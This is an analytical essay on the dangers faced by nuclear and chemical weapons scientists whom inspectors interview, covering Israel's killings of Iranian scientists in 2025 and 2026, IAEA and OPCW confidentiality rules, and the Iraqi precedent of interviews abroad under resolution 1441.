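| Israeli military, 14 June | 9 | Named, first strikes only |
| Israeli military official, 27 June | 11 | Senior nuclear scientists, whole war |
| Israeli tally during the war | At least 14 | Scientists |
| Institute for Science and International Security | 19 | The 11, plus 8 from Iranian media |
| The Telegraph, August | More than 30 | "Researchers" |

*Israel killed 30 Iranian security chiefs and 11 nuclear scientists* (Goller and Landay, 2025), a Reuters report, takes its figures from a military official's summary of the war. Arab News gives a figure of 14 in *Israel killed at least 14 scientists in an unprecedented attack*. The Institute for Science and International Security found 19 names, but it could not connect any of the extra eight with SPND or the Amad Plan. One was the wife of a man on the Israeli list, and another was an AI specialist who may have died only because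 a building across from his home exploded. A third has nearly the same name as one of the 11, and the two may be the same man.

The highest number comes from *Iran Sends Surviving Nuclear Scientists into Hiding* (Swan and Nuki, 2025), a Telegraph report. It may cover a wider group of researchers, or it may come from confusing two figures, since the Israeli official who spoke of eleven scientists also spoke of more than 30 dead security officials. Eleven is the best figure for the scientists Israel says it meant to kill, while 19 is an upper estimate for named people whom someone has described as scientists.

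These totals leave out most of the other people who died in the same buildings. The Washington Post and the investigative group Bellingcat confirmed 71 civilian deaths in five strikes on scientists, according to L'Orient Today's *'Unprecedented operation'*. One strike on a housing complex killed ten civilians, including a two-month-old baby. Another killed the 17-year-old son of its target, Mohammad Reza Seddighi Saber, who was not at home. On the last day of the war, a second strike killed Saber and 15 relatives he had joined for a ceremony in his son's honour. Dawn's *Israeli assassination kills 11 family members alongside Iranian nuclear scientist* gives a lower number for what appears to be the same attack.

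Neighbours did not know they lived near a target, so they could not weigh the risk. Iraj Rasooli, a microbiologist who lived three floors below Tehranchi, lost his daughter, son-in-law and grandson. He told PBS Frontline for its film *Strike on Iran* (2026) that he had known Tehranchi only as a physicist and the head of a university. Iranian minders controlled where the film's reporters went and whom they met, but colleagues abroad checked what the reporters saw against satellite images and video.

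### Further killings in 2026

Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. The IDF (2026) announced that the first strikes had killed Hossein Jabal Amelian, the chairman of SPND, and Reza Mozaffari-Nia, a former chairman. In late March, Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said that strikes had killed two more nuclear scientists in recent days, according to Defensemirror.com's *Israel Killed Two Iranian Nuclear Scientists in Past Days* (2026).

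On 28 March an air strike on the western town of Borujerd killed Ali Fouladvand, SPND's head of research, and members of his family. He had survived an attack in June 2025 that killed his wife, according to Iran International's *Research chief of Iran suspected nuclear weapons program killed in airstrikes* (2026). These reports describe the deaths of at least five scientists in 2026, if the two SPND chairmen count as scientists. Nobody has published a full list for 2026 like the one for 2025.

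### Justifications and legal objections

Israel argues that a weapons programme depends on what a few people know. An Israeli commander who helped plan the killings told PBS Frontline that knowledge is "the core asset of any weaponization program". The Institute for Science and International Security agrees that the killings will slow Iran down. It argues that Iran feared leaks so much that probably only a few people understood how the parts of the programme fitted together, and that their deaths could therefore destroy knowledge that bombing a laboratory would not.

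Critics doubt that the gain lasts. Lova Rinel, an analyst in Paris, said in a report carried by Arab News that earlier killings had delayed the programme without ending it. Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's nuclear agency, said the 2025 killings had no effect and described the dead as university lecturers. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and the president of a university that lost five scientists conceded that replacing them would take time. The IAEA had reported in May 2025 that Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium was growing, but it had found no evidence of a systematic weapons programme.

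The legal dispute is over whether the scientists were civilians. The law of armed conflict forbids deliberate attacks on civilians, but some legal scholars say it might not protect scientists who belonged to the armed forces or took a direct part in hostilities. The answer could differ from one man to the next, since ten of the eleven on the Israeli list held university posts and some of those ten reportedly held military positions as well. Even when a target is lawful, an attacker must not cause civilian deaths that are excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Five strikes killed 71 people, which raises a serious question about whether they met that standard. The killings before 2025 are even harder to defend because they took place outside open war, when a state generally may not kill a person for work he might do later.

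### Names on a UN sanctions list

In March 2007 the Security Council adopted resolution 1747, which extended sanctions on Iran's nuclear and missile programmes. An annex named people whose assets states had to freeze and whose travel they had to report. The United Nations' *Security Council Toughens Sanctions Against Iran, Adds Arms Embargo* (2007) prints the text, whose list of individuals begins with Abbasi and Fakhrizadeh.

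The Council described Fakhrizadeh as a senior defence ministry scientist and the former head of the Physics Research Centre. It added that Iran had refused an IAEA request to interview him about the centre's work. In Abbasi's entry, the Council described him as a senior scientist at the same ministry who worked closely with Fakhrizadeh, but it mentioned no interview request.

A sanctions list has to be public because banks and border officials need the names to enforce it, but an inspectorate has no such reason to publish the names of the people it wants to question. The Council included the IAEA's request in Fakhrizadeh's entry, which told every reader that inspectors considered him an important witness and that his government was keeping him from them.

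There is no good evidence that the list led to the attacks. The attempt on Abbasi came more than three and a half years after the list, and the killing of Fakhrizadeh more than 13 years after it. None of the four scientists killed between 2010 and 2012 was on the list, so their killers must have found their names some other way.

Iran refused to make Fakhrizadeh available to inspectors before the killings of 2010 to 2012, so those killings cannot have been its reason. After 2010, Iran could cite a real danger whenever it refused to make a scientist available, whether or not that danger was its actual reason.

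### Did the IAEA leak the names?

Iran has repeatedly accused the IAEA of helping the killers. After Ahmadi Roshan's death in January 2012, Iran told the United Nations it suspected the killers had used information from UN bodies, including the sanctions list and IAEA interviews. Iranian officials said he had met inspectors shortly before his death. In June 2025 Iranian media reported that documents obtained from Israel showed the agency had given Israel the names of scientists who were later killed. In November 2026 Eslami said the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, was relaying information to Iran's enemies. Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026) reports no evidence for this and no immediate response from the agency.

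The full accusation is true only if the IAEA had the scientists' names and passed them on, and the attackers needed them.

**The IAEA knew some of the names.** It had asked to interview Fakhrizadeh, so it knew of him. According to a December 2011 news agency report cited by the Institute for Science and International Security, Iran had told the IAEA that Asghar Hashemitabar, an expert on detonations, worked in the nuclear programme, but did not let it question him. In 2012 a German newspaper, citing intelligence sources, reported that the IAEA also knew Saber's identity. Hashemitabar and Saber both died in June 2025. No public evidence shows that the IAEA had all eleven names, let alone the men's current addresses.

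**There is no proof that the agency passed names to Israel.** Iran's 2012 claim rests on timing. Inspectors visited Natanz regularly, so a supervisor there could easily have met them, but an attacker could have chosen him for his job without their help. The 2025 claim depends on Iran's own account of the documents, and would be much stronger if outsiders could examine them and confirm where they came from. The IAEA's statute forbids its staff to disclose confidential information they learn in their work. That rule does not show that nobody did so, but it gives Iran grounds for complaint if someone did.

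However, a leak would not have required a decision by the agency's leaders. The December 2011 report about Hashemitabar relied on diplomats, so what Iran had told the agency about him had somehow reached people willing to talk to a journalist. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) shows that journalists had seen a confidential IAEA report on Iran by the morning of 13 November 2026, the same day the agency sent it to member states. Both cases show that information can leak after the agency shares it with governments, even if every inspector keeps quiet, but neither proves that Israel learned a target's name from the IAEA.

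**The attackers had many other sources.** Iran's case is weakest on this point. Before June 2025, the United States had publicly sanctioned seven of the eleven men on the Israeli list. Three of the other four had published papers with Shahriari, who died in 2010. The table draws on biographies compiled by the Institute for Science and International Security.

| Scientist killed in June 2025 | Sanctions before his death | Another public trace |
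|---|---|---|
| Fereydoon Abbasi | UN 2007, US 2012 | Former head of Iran's nuclear agency |
| Mohammad Mehdi Tehranchi | US, by 2020 | University president |
| Mansour Asgari | US 2019 | Physics professor |
| Akbar Motalebizadeh | US 2019 | Published with Borji |
| Saeed Borji | US 2019 | Published with Motalebizadeh |
| Asghar Hashemitabar | US 2019 | Press reports in 2011 and 2012 |
| Mohammad Reza Seddighi Saber | US, May 2025 | Press report in 2012 |
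| Abdolhamid Minouchehr | None mentioned | Published with Shahriari |
| Ahmadreza Zolfaghari | None mentioned | Published with Shahriari |
| Amir Hossein Feghhi | None mentioned | Published with Shahriari |
| Ali Bakouei | None mentioned | Represented Iranian science abroad |

Israel also had secret sources. In 2018 its agents stole an archive of the Amad Plan from Tehran, including minutes of meetings that several of these men attended. According to L'Orient Today, Israeli intelligence drew up a list of about 100 scientists and narrowed it to about a dozen, with a file on each man's work, movements and homes based on decades of espionage. An IAEA interview request would have added little to such a file.

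Fouladvand's case supports the same conclusion. The US State Department put him on its sanctions list on 1 October 2025, more than three months after the attack that killed his wife. If he was the target, Israel had identified him before the State Department listed him.

The IAEA held some names, and information about its work has leaked through other people, but nobody has shown that the attackers needed the names or the leaks. Iran may still be right to worry about future interviews. The hardest part for Israel was probably choosing the dozen scientists who mattered most, and inspectors make a similar choice when they decide whom to question.

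In an invented example, a foreign service has a list of 100 scientists, ten of whom the programme could not replace. A name picked at random has a 10% chance of being one of the ten. If inspectors ask to question 12 people, including eight of the ten, and the request leaks, a name picked at random from the inspectors' list has a 67% chance (8/12). If the inspectors instead ask to question 60 people, including all ten, the chance is 17% (10/60).

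| All numbers invented | People on the list | Irreplaceable people on it | Chance that a random name is irreplaceable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign service's own list | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Leaked list of a narrow round of interviews | 12 | 8 | 67% |
| Leaked list of a broad round of interviews | 60 | 10 | 17% |

Interviewing widely therefore protects the most important witnesses, though it takes inspectors more time and exposes more people to officials who may punish them. It does not help if the answers leak too. An engineer who names the colleague who solved the hardest problem in a design identifies that person without their consent.

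### Execution for passing nuclear secrets

Iranian scientists also face danger from their own government, which has executed people for allegedly giving nuclear information to its enemies. Shahram Amiri, a nuclear scientist, disappeared on a pilgrimage to Saudi Arabia in 2009 and turned up in the United States. He said American agents had kidnapped him, while US officials said he had come freely and provided information. In July 2010 he returned to Iran, where he had left his wife and young son, and officials welcomed him as a hero. Iran later imprisoned him and hanged him in August 2016 for passing secrets to the United States. Like Hussein Kamel in Iraq, he had been safer abroad but went home trusting that his government would not punish him.

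Iran hanged Rouzbeh Vadi, also a nuclear scientist, in August 2025. Ynetnews' *‘Dead men walking’* reports that the authorities accused him of passing information to Israel and helping it kill his colleagues. Little is publicly known about the case beyond the government's version, and a state that has just lost its leading scientists to foreign spies has a strong motive to find someone to blame.

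Iran accused both men of helping a foreign state, not of answering inspectors' questions, but Iranian officials have blurred the difference. If the head of Iran's nuclear agency says that the IAEA's director relays information to the enemy, a scientist who tells an inspector something Iran wanted to hide could look to a prosecutor like a spy, and perhaps like an accomplice in the next killing. Each assassination makes such charges more plausible to the public and the likely sentence harsher.

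Foreign offers of money for information increase the danger to scientists who talk to inspectors. During the war of June 2025, Israel promised rewards and safety to Iranians who informed on secret nuclear work, and used social media to threaten scientists with death if they worked on weapons. The United States more recently offered up to $20 million for information about the nuclear programme. According to the Associated Press, Iran complained about that offer in a letter to the IAEA and stressed that the agency must keep what it learns confidential. An informer may find $20 million worth the risk, but a scientist who wants only to answer inspectors' questions may come under the same suspicion without being paid.

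### Scientists in hiding and inspections on hold

After the war of June 2025, Iran moved most of its surviving nuclear scientists out of their homes and university posts. A senior Iranian official told The Telegraph that they and their families were living in safe houses in Tehran or villas on the northern coast, and that people with no connection to the nuclear programme had taken over their teaching. The official said the authorities had asked the scientists whether they still trusted their bodyguards. Ynetnews reported that some did not and received new ones.

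Hiding is poor protection against an intelligence service that has agents inside the country. In June 2025, a drone strike killed a scientist in a safe house in central Tehran, according to Ynetnews' *Inside a safehouse*. Saber died in a northern town near the Caspian Sea, and Fouladvand died far from the capital.

Hiding a scientist also makes it much harder for inspectors to interview him independently. They can reach him only through the state, and his guards know when he leaves, whom he meets and for how long. Iran can refuse a meeting by saying that it would reveal where he lives, and, as in Iraq, inspectors can learn almost nothing from such a refusal.

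The killings have also permanently removed witnesses. In August and September 2003 the leaders of the Amad Plan met to decide how to shrink the programme and hide what remained. The Institute for Science and International Security quotes four of them from the minutes, Abbasi, Shahriari, Alimohammadi and Tehranchi, all of whom have since died in attacks. At least nine of the eleven men on the Israeli list had worked in the plan, and Israel says it also destroyed a copy of the archive in Tehran. Even if Iran gave inspectors full access, they could no longer ask these men what they had meant to preserve and where.

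Soon after the ceasefire, in July 2025, a law took effect in Iran that suspended cooperation with the IAEA until the Supreme National Security Council judged that the country's nuclear sites and scientists were secure. Some Iranians wanted to go further. Saber's brother called for Iran to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which would remove the main legal basis for inspections.

By November 2026 inspectors had still not returned to the sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025, though they had visited the nuclear power plant at Bushehr in September. They could not verify what had happened to Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. Iran told the IAEA in November that talks on resuming monitoring could not proceed while the US president was threatening to attack its nuclear facilities, the Associated Press reported. Iran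 also reaffirmed its commitment to full inspections once legal and practical conditions allowed. On 29 November Eslami added that the agency could not demand inspections under threat while refusing to condemn the strikes, according to *Iran's supreme leader Khamenei orders intelligence overhaul* in The Jerusalem Post.

It is unclear how much of this deadlock comes from the killings. Iran also objects to the bombing of its facilities, and a government with uranium to hide would have reason to keep inspectors out anyway. But the IAEA cannot give the assurance of scientists' safety that Iran's law requires. Although the agency can guard its files and limit who sees a name, it cannot stop Israel or the United States from attacking a scientist they have already identified. Only those governments could give that assurance.

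## Confidentiality: what inspectors can and cannot promise

An inspectorate cannot stop a government from arresting or attacking a scientist, but it can try to keep up to three facts secret: that inspectors interviewed the scientist, what the scientist said, and which statement led to which finding. Different people can uncover each fact, so an inspector who promises confidentiality may be able to keep only part of the promise.

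### Who can uncover what

The home state can usually find out who met the inspectors by watching. On 6 February 2003, Iraqi officials announced at a press conference that a private interview was taking place, according to VOA's *UN Inspectors Conduct Private Interviews with Iraqi Scientists* (2003). Twelve days later, a news camera filmed a scientist leaving a Baghdad hotel after an interview and getting into his car. Reuters' *Iraqi scientists have said they will agree to interviews* (2003) does not name him, but anyone who knew him could have recognised him. UN News reported that the UN's spokesman also told the press each interviewee's field and how long the conversation lasted, such as two and a half hours with a chemical engineer.

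In December 2002, the IAEA's chief spokesman refused to discuss "who, how or how many" people the agency was interviewing, according to Gulf News. His silence could hardly hide the interviewees from the Iraqi government, but it made them harder for anyone else to identify. Secrecy about who met the inspectors therefore protects scientists better from public exposure than from reprisal by their own government.

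Several people can reveal what a scientist said. A minder hears it at once, as does anyone listening through a hidden microphone. An interpreter, an inspector or a member state that receives the inspectors' report can pass it on later. The security services can also call the scientist in for questioning.

A government can work out who gave inspectors a piece of information even if nobody leaks anything. If inspectors dig at an undeclared site the morning after they talked to its former manager, the government can guess why they went there. An inspectorate can hide the source only by waiting to use what it has learned, or sometimes by not using it at all.

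### What the treaties protect

The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972) sets out the standard terms for inspections in states that have given up nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under paragraph 5, the agency must take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets and other confidential information, and it may not pass what it learns to "any State, organization or person". It may share specific information with staff who need it and with the Board of Governors, on which member states sit, but only as far as the agency's work requires.

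Read literally, "any State" includes the scientist's own, so the IAEA could cite the clause if a government demanded to know what an engineer had told inspectors. But other paragraphs of the agreement weaken this protection. The state may send officials to accompany inspectors, and the IAEA must inform the state of inspection results and the agency's conclusions. The scientist is also not a party to the agreement. Only the state and the IAEA can take a dispute to the Board or to arbitration, and a government is unlikely to object that the IAEA disclosed too much to it about its own engineer.

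The Chemical Weapons Convention has more detailed rules in the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*. Information is confidential if the state it came from designates it as such, or if the OPCW's Director-General judges that a leak could damage that state or the working of the treaty. Staff may see it only if they need to, and must keep it secret even after they leave the organisation. The OPCW may release any information if the state it concerns consents, without asking the person who supplied it.

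A Director-General who wanted to protect an interviewee could argue that a leak would damage the treaty, because other witnesses would stop talking. The Director-General could also cite the OPCW's *Confidentiality Supplement* (2008), which requires staff to consider possible damage to "any national of a State Party", including a scientist, when they decide how sensitive an item is. Both arguments could help keep a statement from other governments and the press, but not from the inspected state, which has separate rights to information.

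Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's verification rules, the inspected state's representatives may observe everything the inspectors do and request copies of the information they gather about its facilities. The state receives written preliminary findings within 24 hours of the end of an inspection. Inspectors must write their final report within ten days and give it to the state immediately. The confidentiality rules let staff remove sensitive material only from versions that go outside the OPCW and the inspected state, so the interviewee's government can read the full report.

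The rules are looser when inspectors investigate an alleged chemical attack. They may interview victims, eyewitnesses and medical staff, and the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Investigations in Cases of Alleged Use of Chemical Weapons* does not mention state representatives in the room. The medics from Douma, whom the Syrian authorities pressed to give false testimony, were such witnesses. But the general rules, including the state's right to observe, still apply wherever the special ones do not differ. Inspectors can therefore argue for a private interview but cannot guarantee one, and the list of witnesses does not include a chemist who only designed the weapon.

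An interviewee also has little recourse after a leak. The Director-General can discipline the person responsible and, in serious cases, waive that person's immunity from the courts, but the OPCW itself is not liable. The Director-General must investigate if a state alleges a breach, but may decide whether a scientist's allegation has enough evidence behind it to justify an investigation.

So neither treaty's confidentiality rules protect interviewees from their own governments. The rules mainly protect states and companies, which had good reason to worry about foreign inspectors in their plants. Under the annex, OPCW staff should, where possible, store information in a form that does not directly identify its source facility. The same method could hide a person's identity, but the annex does not require this.

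### UNSCOM and the intelligence services

Even good confidentiality rules depend on the people who apply them. According to UNMOVIC, national governments lent UNSCOM almost all its headquarters staff and inspectors and kept paying them. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence agencies had been involved in UNSCOM's work. Arms Control Today wrote at the time that the reports might have "fatally undermined" UNSCOM's credibility.

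In March 1999 The Washington Post reported that US technicians had hidden antennas in UNSCOM equipment to intercept microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, UNSCOM did not know about this operation, which had nothing to do with banned weapons. The Clinton administration had already confirmed a separate operation to intercept the coded radio traffic of Iraq's security services. A White House spokesman acknowledged that the United States had gathered intelligence but said everything it did was to support UNSCOM, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*.

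None of these reports describes an interviewee's answers reaching an intelligence service, or a scientist suffering as a result. But they show that an UNSCOM inspector could promise secrecy in good faith without knowing what a colleague was doing for another employer. This history also makes it easier to believe Iran's unproven accusation that the IAEA leaked scientists' names.

UNMOVIC hired nearly all its staff on UN contracts, though perhaps a third of UNSCOM's experienced people stayed on. Apart from its head, only one office could receive intelligence from governments. Still, both inspectorates had trouble keeping track of their files, and some documents disappeared or were stolen. A member state had helped provide the encryption for their messages. The inspectorates knew that some countries might be able to break it, but their priority was to stop Iraq from reading the messages, and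 they sent the most sensitive material by messenger. This was a sensible defence against Iraqi reprisals, but it protected scientists poorly against exposure to other countries, because those best at breaking codes may also be the ones looking for scientists to kill.

### Techniques from human rights fieldwork

Human rights investigators also talk to people whom a government may punish. The UN's *Training Manual on Human Rights Monitoring* advises field officers to interview a significant number of people in a community so that attention does not fall on a few. Weapons inspectors could do the same by questioning a whole department, including people who probably know nothing useful. They would have to give everyone about the same time, since a four-hour interview among many short ones would stand out.

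An interviewer should also never tell one witness what another has said. Doing so may endanger the witness who is quoted, and it shows the listener that the interviewer does not keep secrets. Inspectors who follow this rule lose a useful way to challenge false answers. The ISG used this method when it told a detainee what three colleagues had said about him.

Interviews should take place where there is little surveillance and the meeting won't look suspicious. Hotels are among the riskiest places, yet inspectors in Baghdad used them. Human rights officers are harder to watch if they travel around the country, and they should generally avoid government vehicles. Chemical weapons inspectors have less freedom, because under the Chemical Weapons Convention the inspected state provides or arranges their transport, working space, lodging and, if needed, interpreters.

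An interpreter hears everything, so the UN guide recommends background checks and, if possible, interpreters from outside the area. European monitors in the former Yugoslavia hired university students as interpreters for two weeks at a time so that none of them learned too much. Weapons inspectors would struggle to do the same, since UNMOVIC never had enough interpreters who understood both the technology and local Iraqi usage. Many Iraqi scientists spoke English and could have done without an interpreter, but UNMOVIC held that they should have the right to use their own language, to reduce the risk of misspeaking.

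Before the interview, the interviewer should explain who will handle the information and ask whether the report may cite the witness's name or particular details. Afterwards, officers can number the file and store the list of names elsewhere. They should agree with the witness on how to keep in touch, and make clear that they cannot guarantee anyone's safety. Some witnesses want a card showing that the UN has interviewed them because they hope it will restrain the police, but others would be afraid to carry one. To be honest with the witness, a chemical weapons inspector would also have to explain that the witness's government will receive the report.

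Human rights bodies also seek promises from the government itself. According to the *Training Manual on Human Rights Monitoring*, the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights requires governments to promise no reprisals against witnesses as a condition of its missions. Colombia promised that nobody would face threats, reprisals or prosecution merely for contact with the UN human rights office there. The confidentiality rules of the IAEA and the Chemical Weapons Convention include no such promise. A brutal government might break such a promise, but inspectors could then accuse it of violating an agreement, without having to argue about how it treats its citizens in general.

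These methods work best for victims and bystanders whom the government may not know about. They work less well for weapons scientists, whose names are on a programme's staff list. The UN guide also notes that interviews with government officials are generally not confidential, and many weapons scientists work for the state.

### How many people could have talked

Interviewing many people protects a source only if many of them knew what the source disclosed. Suppose inspectors publish a fact they must have heard from one interviewee, and the government has no other clue to who it was. If they interviewed five people who all knew the fact, the government can assign each a 20% chance of being the source. With 60 such people, the chance falls below 2%. But if only three of the 60 knew the fact, the other 57 don't protect the source, and the chance for each of the three is 33%.

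| People interviewed (invented) | How many knew the fact | What else the government believes | Suspicion on the person who talked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | Nothing | 20% |
| 60 | 60 | Nothing | 1.7% |
| 60 | 60 | This person is ten times as likely to talk as anyone else | 14% |
| 60 | 3 | Nothing | 33% |
| 60 | 3 | There is an even chance that the fact came from a document | 17% |

The last row shows how other evidence can protect a witness. If inspectors could have found the fact in purchase records, the government cannot be sure that anyone talked. The 14% row shows that a large group gives less cover to someone the authorities already distrust.

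The hypothetical scientist described earlier would accept at most a 5% chance of discovery. If the government punishes one suspect at random, staying within that limit requires at least 20 interviewees who knew the fact. If a threat to the scientist's family lowers the limit to 1.25%, it requires 80. UNMOVIC held only 14 private interviews in Iraq. Even if all 14 people had known the same secret, each would have had a 7% chance of being picked, which is above even the 5% limit. They are unlikely to have shared one, because UNMOVIC was investigating biological weapons, chemical weapons and missiles.

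A government can also shrink the group of possible sources in advance by limiting the names it gives inspectors. Blix (2003), in *An Update on Inspection*, told the Security Council that Iraq had added about 80 names to its original list, but the list still left out most of the people UNSCOM had known of. When inspectors rely on such a list, fewer people could have disclosed any particular fact to them.

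Several disclosures can together identify a source even if none of them would alone. If twelve interviewees knew where a plant was and ten knew who supplied its pumps, but only two knew both, a report that credits both facts to one person leaves two suspects. Inspectors can avoid this by not revealing how many sources they had.

All these figures apply only if the government wants to find the person who talked. If it is willing to punish everyone who might have talked, each of three suspects is in as much danger as a single suspect would be. Sixty suspects are probably safer, because imprisoning them all would destroy the government's programme.

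### Checking what a secret witness says

Secrecy makes testimony harder to check. An unnamed witness may be mistaken, have a grudge or work for a foreign intelligence service. The accused state cannot properly answer without knowing when and where the witness saw something, but those details may reveal who the witness is. Other states may have to decide on sanctions or even war based on the testimony. According to the United Nations, Blix told the Security Council in February 2003, after the United States had presented its intelligence on Iraq, that inspectors must rely on evidence they can examine themselves and "present publicly", a standard that a secret statement cannot meet on its own.

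Inspectors can use what a scientist tells them in confidence to decide where to look. If the scientist names a building, inspectors can take samples there and cite only the samples in their report. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspected state may keep a portion of every sample, so it can challenge the result without knowing about the scientist. To hide why they chose the building, inspectors can visit several others in the same week or wait a while before going, though waiting gives the state time to clean up.

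This approach fails when there is nothing to sample, for instance if the secret is an order to keep a team together so that it can resume work later. In that case, one group of inspectors could check whether the witness was in a position to know, while another writes a summary without identifying details. Several witnesses who agree are more convincing than one, provided they did not all hear the same rumour. Other governments would still have to trust the inspectorate's judgement, and after UNSCOM some would not.

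The objection is therefore strong against using secret testimony to accuse a state, but weak against using it to plan an inspection. UNMOVIC's experience supports this distinction. Its inspectors tended to treat interviews like court testimony that they could later use against the interviewee or colleagues, and UNMOVIC came to see this as hazardous because mistranslations were so common.

### Proof of having said nothing

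Scientists who reveal nothing to inspectors may need to prove it, and Blix suggested in January 2003 that this might be why Iraqis would speak only with an official present. A tape of the interview can also provide that proof.

But a tape that clears one scientist makes the others look guiltier. Suppose inspectors interview 20 people who all know a secret, and one of them reveals it. Without tapes, the suspicion on each is 5%. If 15 people then give the police recordings that show they said nothing, the suspicion rises to 20% for each of the remaining five. At the next round of interviews, everyone has a reason to ask for a tape, and the government can treat anyone who comes back without one as a traitor. Secret ballots give voters no proof of how they voted for the same reason, because an employer could demand to see it.

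A rule that nobody may tape interviews therefore best protects people who want to talk. But people with nothing to reveal would have no recording to defend themselves with, and may refuse to come, as most of those UNMOVIC asked did. Inspectors could keep the only recording, which would help them settle disagreements about what an interviewee had meant. The scientist would still have nothing to show the police, and would also have to worry about the recording leaking. The *Training Manual on Human Rights Monitoring* advises against taping in most circumstances, for security reasons. Officers who do record should keep the witness's name off the tape and hide the tape afterwards.

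The IAEA's taped interviews were useful in Iraq, where the scientists had no revived nuclear programme to reveal. If there had been one, a scientist who had to take the tape home could not have safely mentioned it.

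## Interviews abroad, visas and asylum

Inspectors cannot hide an interview from a government that watches the hotel, and they often have to give that government their findings. Before the 2003 war, the Security Council let inspectors in Iraq take scientists and their families out of the country.

### What resolution 1441 allowed

Paragraph 5 of resolution 1441 let inspectors hold interviews abroad and help interviewees and their family members travel. The resolution appears in full in the United Nations' *Security Council Holds Iraq in ‘Material Breach’ of Disarmament Obligations* (2002).

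Under the resolution, Iraq could not lawfully stop a scientist from going to an interview abroad. The resolution put no duty on anyone else, so inspectors did not have to hold interviews abroad, scientists did not have to attend them, and no country had to admit the scientists. Its paragraph on interviews does not mention asylum or define "family members", so inspectors could not tell from it whether a married brother counted.

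The resolution also did not give scientists a discreet way to leave. Under a letter annexed to it, Iraq was to supply escorts to help inspectors communicate with the people they wanted to interview. UNMOVIC's own route out was an air shuttle from Saddam International Airport to Larnaca, Cyprus, where it had an office. A scientist could hardly have boarded that plane with a spouse and children without the government noticing.

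### The case for taking scientists out

The US government wanted inspectors to use the power quickly. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, argued that removing scientists from Iraq was one way to protect them and their families from threats. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Vows to Give Asylum to Key Iraqis*, US officials believed about 500 of the 18,000 people who had worked on Iraq's weapons might know something important. They gave inspectors 80 to 100 names, and in January 2003 they pressed Hans Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, to start inviting about two dozen of these people to Cyprus.

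Five American experts on weapons proliferation, including David Albright, president of the Institute for Science and International Security, and Frank von Hippel of Princeton University, had made a fuller case in a letter to senators on 22 October 2002, which the institute published (Institute for Science and International Security, 2002). They expected that most scientists would not want to go home after an interview abroad and would need asylum, which only a state can grant. The letter quoted Charles Duelfer, a former deputy head of UNSCOM who later led the ISG, as saying that UNSCOM "could have quickly accounted for the weapons programs" if it had been able to hand out 100 green cards, which allow permanent residence in the United States.

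Duelfer's claim assumes that governments would have believed the scientists. Relocation can free witnesses to tell the truth, but it does not ensure that governments will believe them when the truth is unwelcome. In 1995, Hussein Kamel told UN inspectors from the safety of Jordan that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons, yet US officials later cited his defection as evidence of how much Iraq concealed.

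The letter also argued that resettling even a few dozen nuclear scientists would devastate Saddam's ability to rebuild his nuclear programme. Resettlement would do without bloodshed what Israel has tried to do in Iran by killing scientists. But if inspectors interview scientists abroad partly to deprive a country of them, even a government with no banned weapons has a reason to obstruct the interviews.

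### What Blix and ElBaradei wanted first

Blix doubted from the start that inspectors could take people abroad for interviews if Iraq was unwilling to let them go. He raised the question at a press conference on 15 November 2002, where he also said he understood the need for such interviews, according to the Iraq Inquiry chapter *Development of UK strategy and options, November 2002 to January 2003*.

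Some American officials wanted inspectors to remove experts by force if necessary. *Spiriting away scientists* (Nadis) reports that Blix answered that the inspectors would not abduct anyone or act as a "defection agency". On 19 December 2002, Blix told the Security Council that interviews abroad were an option but that inspectors could not take anyone out of Iraq without their consent (*Notes for briefing the Security Council regarding inspections in Iraq*).

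A summons that a scientist cannot refuse has some merit, because the scientist can tell the police that they had to go, instead of having to explain why they accepted an invitation. But a person taken abroad by force has no particular reason to be candid, and compulsion does nothing for relatives who stay behind. According to Dawn, Blix also did not want anyone to accuse the UN of intimidation. He was right to insist on consent, although the government could put pressure on a scientist making that decision in Baghdad.

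Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, was more willing to conduct interviews abroad. On 13 December he said the agency would "not hesitate" to question people abroad if it needed to, Dawn reported. Later that month he added the condition that scientists must be sure of either asylum or a safe return to Iraq. The IAEA (2002) said it was also considering the exposure scientists would receive by leaving, and whether their families agreed to go.

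Only Iraq could promise a safe return, and it had already broken such a promise to Hussein Kamel. Asylum depended mainly on the United States, which in December would not give a blanket assurance. Gulf News' *Inspectors press U.S. on asylum for scientists* quotes an unnamed UN inspection official who feared Washington would turn away a scientist who "just repeated the official line". The inspectors might then have to send a whole family back to be killed or harmed.

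Iraq's central claim, that it no longer had stockpiles, turned out to be true. A scientist who repeated it might have been candid and still have lost the chance of asylum. Making asylum depend on revelations excludes honest witnesses who have nothing to reveal and gives others a reason to invent something.

The inspectors also needed a country to host the interviews. They considered Cyprus, Jordan and Turkey, but nobody had formally asked any of the three when Gulf News reported on the talks. UN officials wondered whether Cyprus would issue 42 visas for one interviewee's extended family.

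### Why no interview took place

Neither inspectorate used its power under paragraph 5 to take Iraqis abroad for interviews, according to Squassoni. The IAEA confirms that it had not reached that stage when inspections stopped in March 2003. By then it had worked out where to hold the interviews, what asylum guarantees they required and whom to invite. In the last weeks of inspections it interviewed three Iraqi exiles outside Iraq, but they had already left on their own.

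Accounts of Iraq's position differ. Squassoni writes that by the end of December Iraq had agreed to let weapons scientists decide for themselves whether to leave. *Iraqi Scientists Staying Put* (2003), published on 10 January, cites a Washington Post report that interviews abroad were effectively ruled out. Both may be right, since a government can permit people to leave while making them too afraid to go.

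The inspectors were also slow. The United States promised in January to resettle scientists who provided information, but on 7 March, eleven days before the inspectors left Iraq, Blix intended to request interviews abroad and had not yet done so, according to UNMOVIC. Settling questions of asylum and location had taken most of the four months since resolution 1441, though governments could have settled them before the inspections began.

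Squassoni knew of no defector from the Iraqi weapons programmes during those months, so the American promise did not by itself lead anyone to defect. This is weak evidence against relocation, because the inspectors never gave any scientist a concrete offer that covered a named family.

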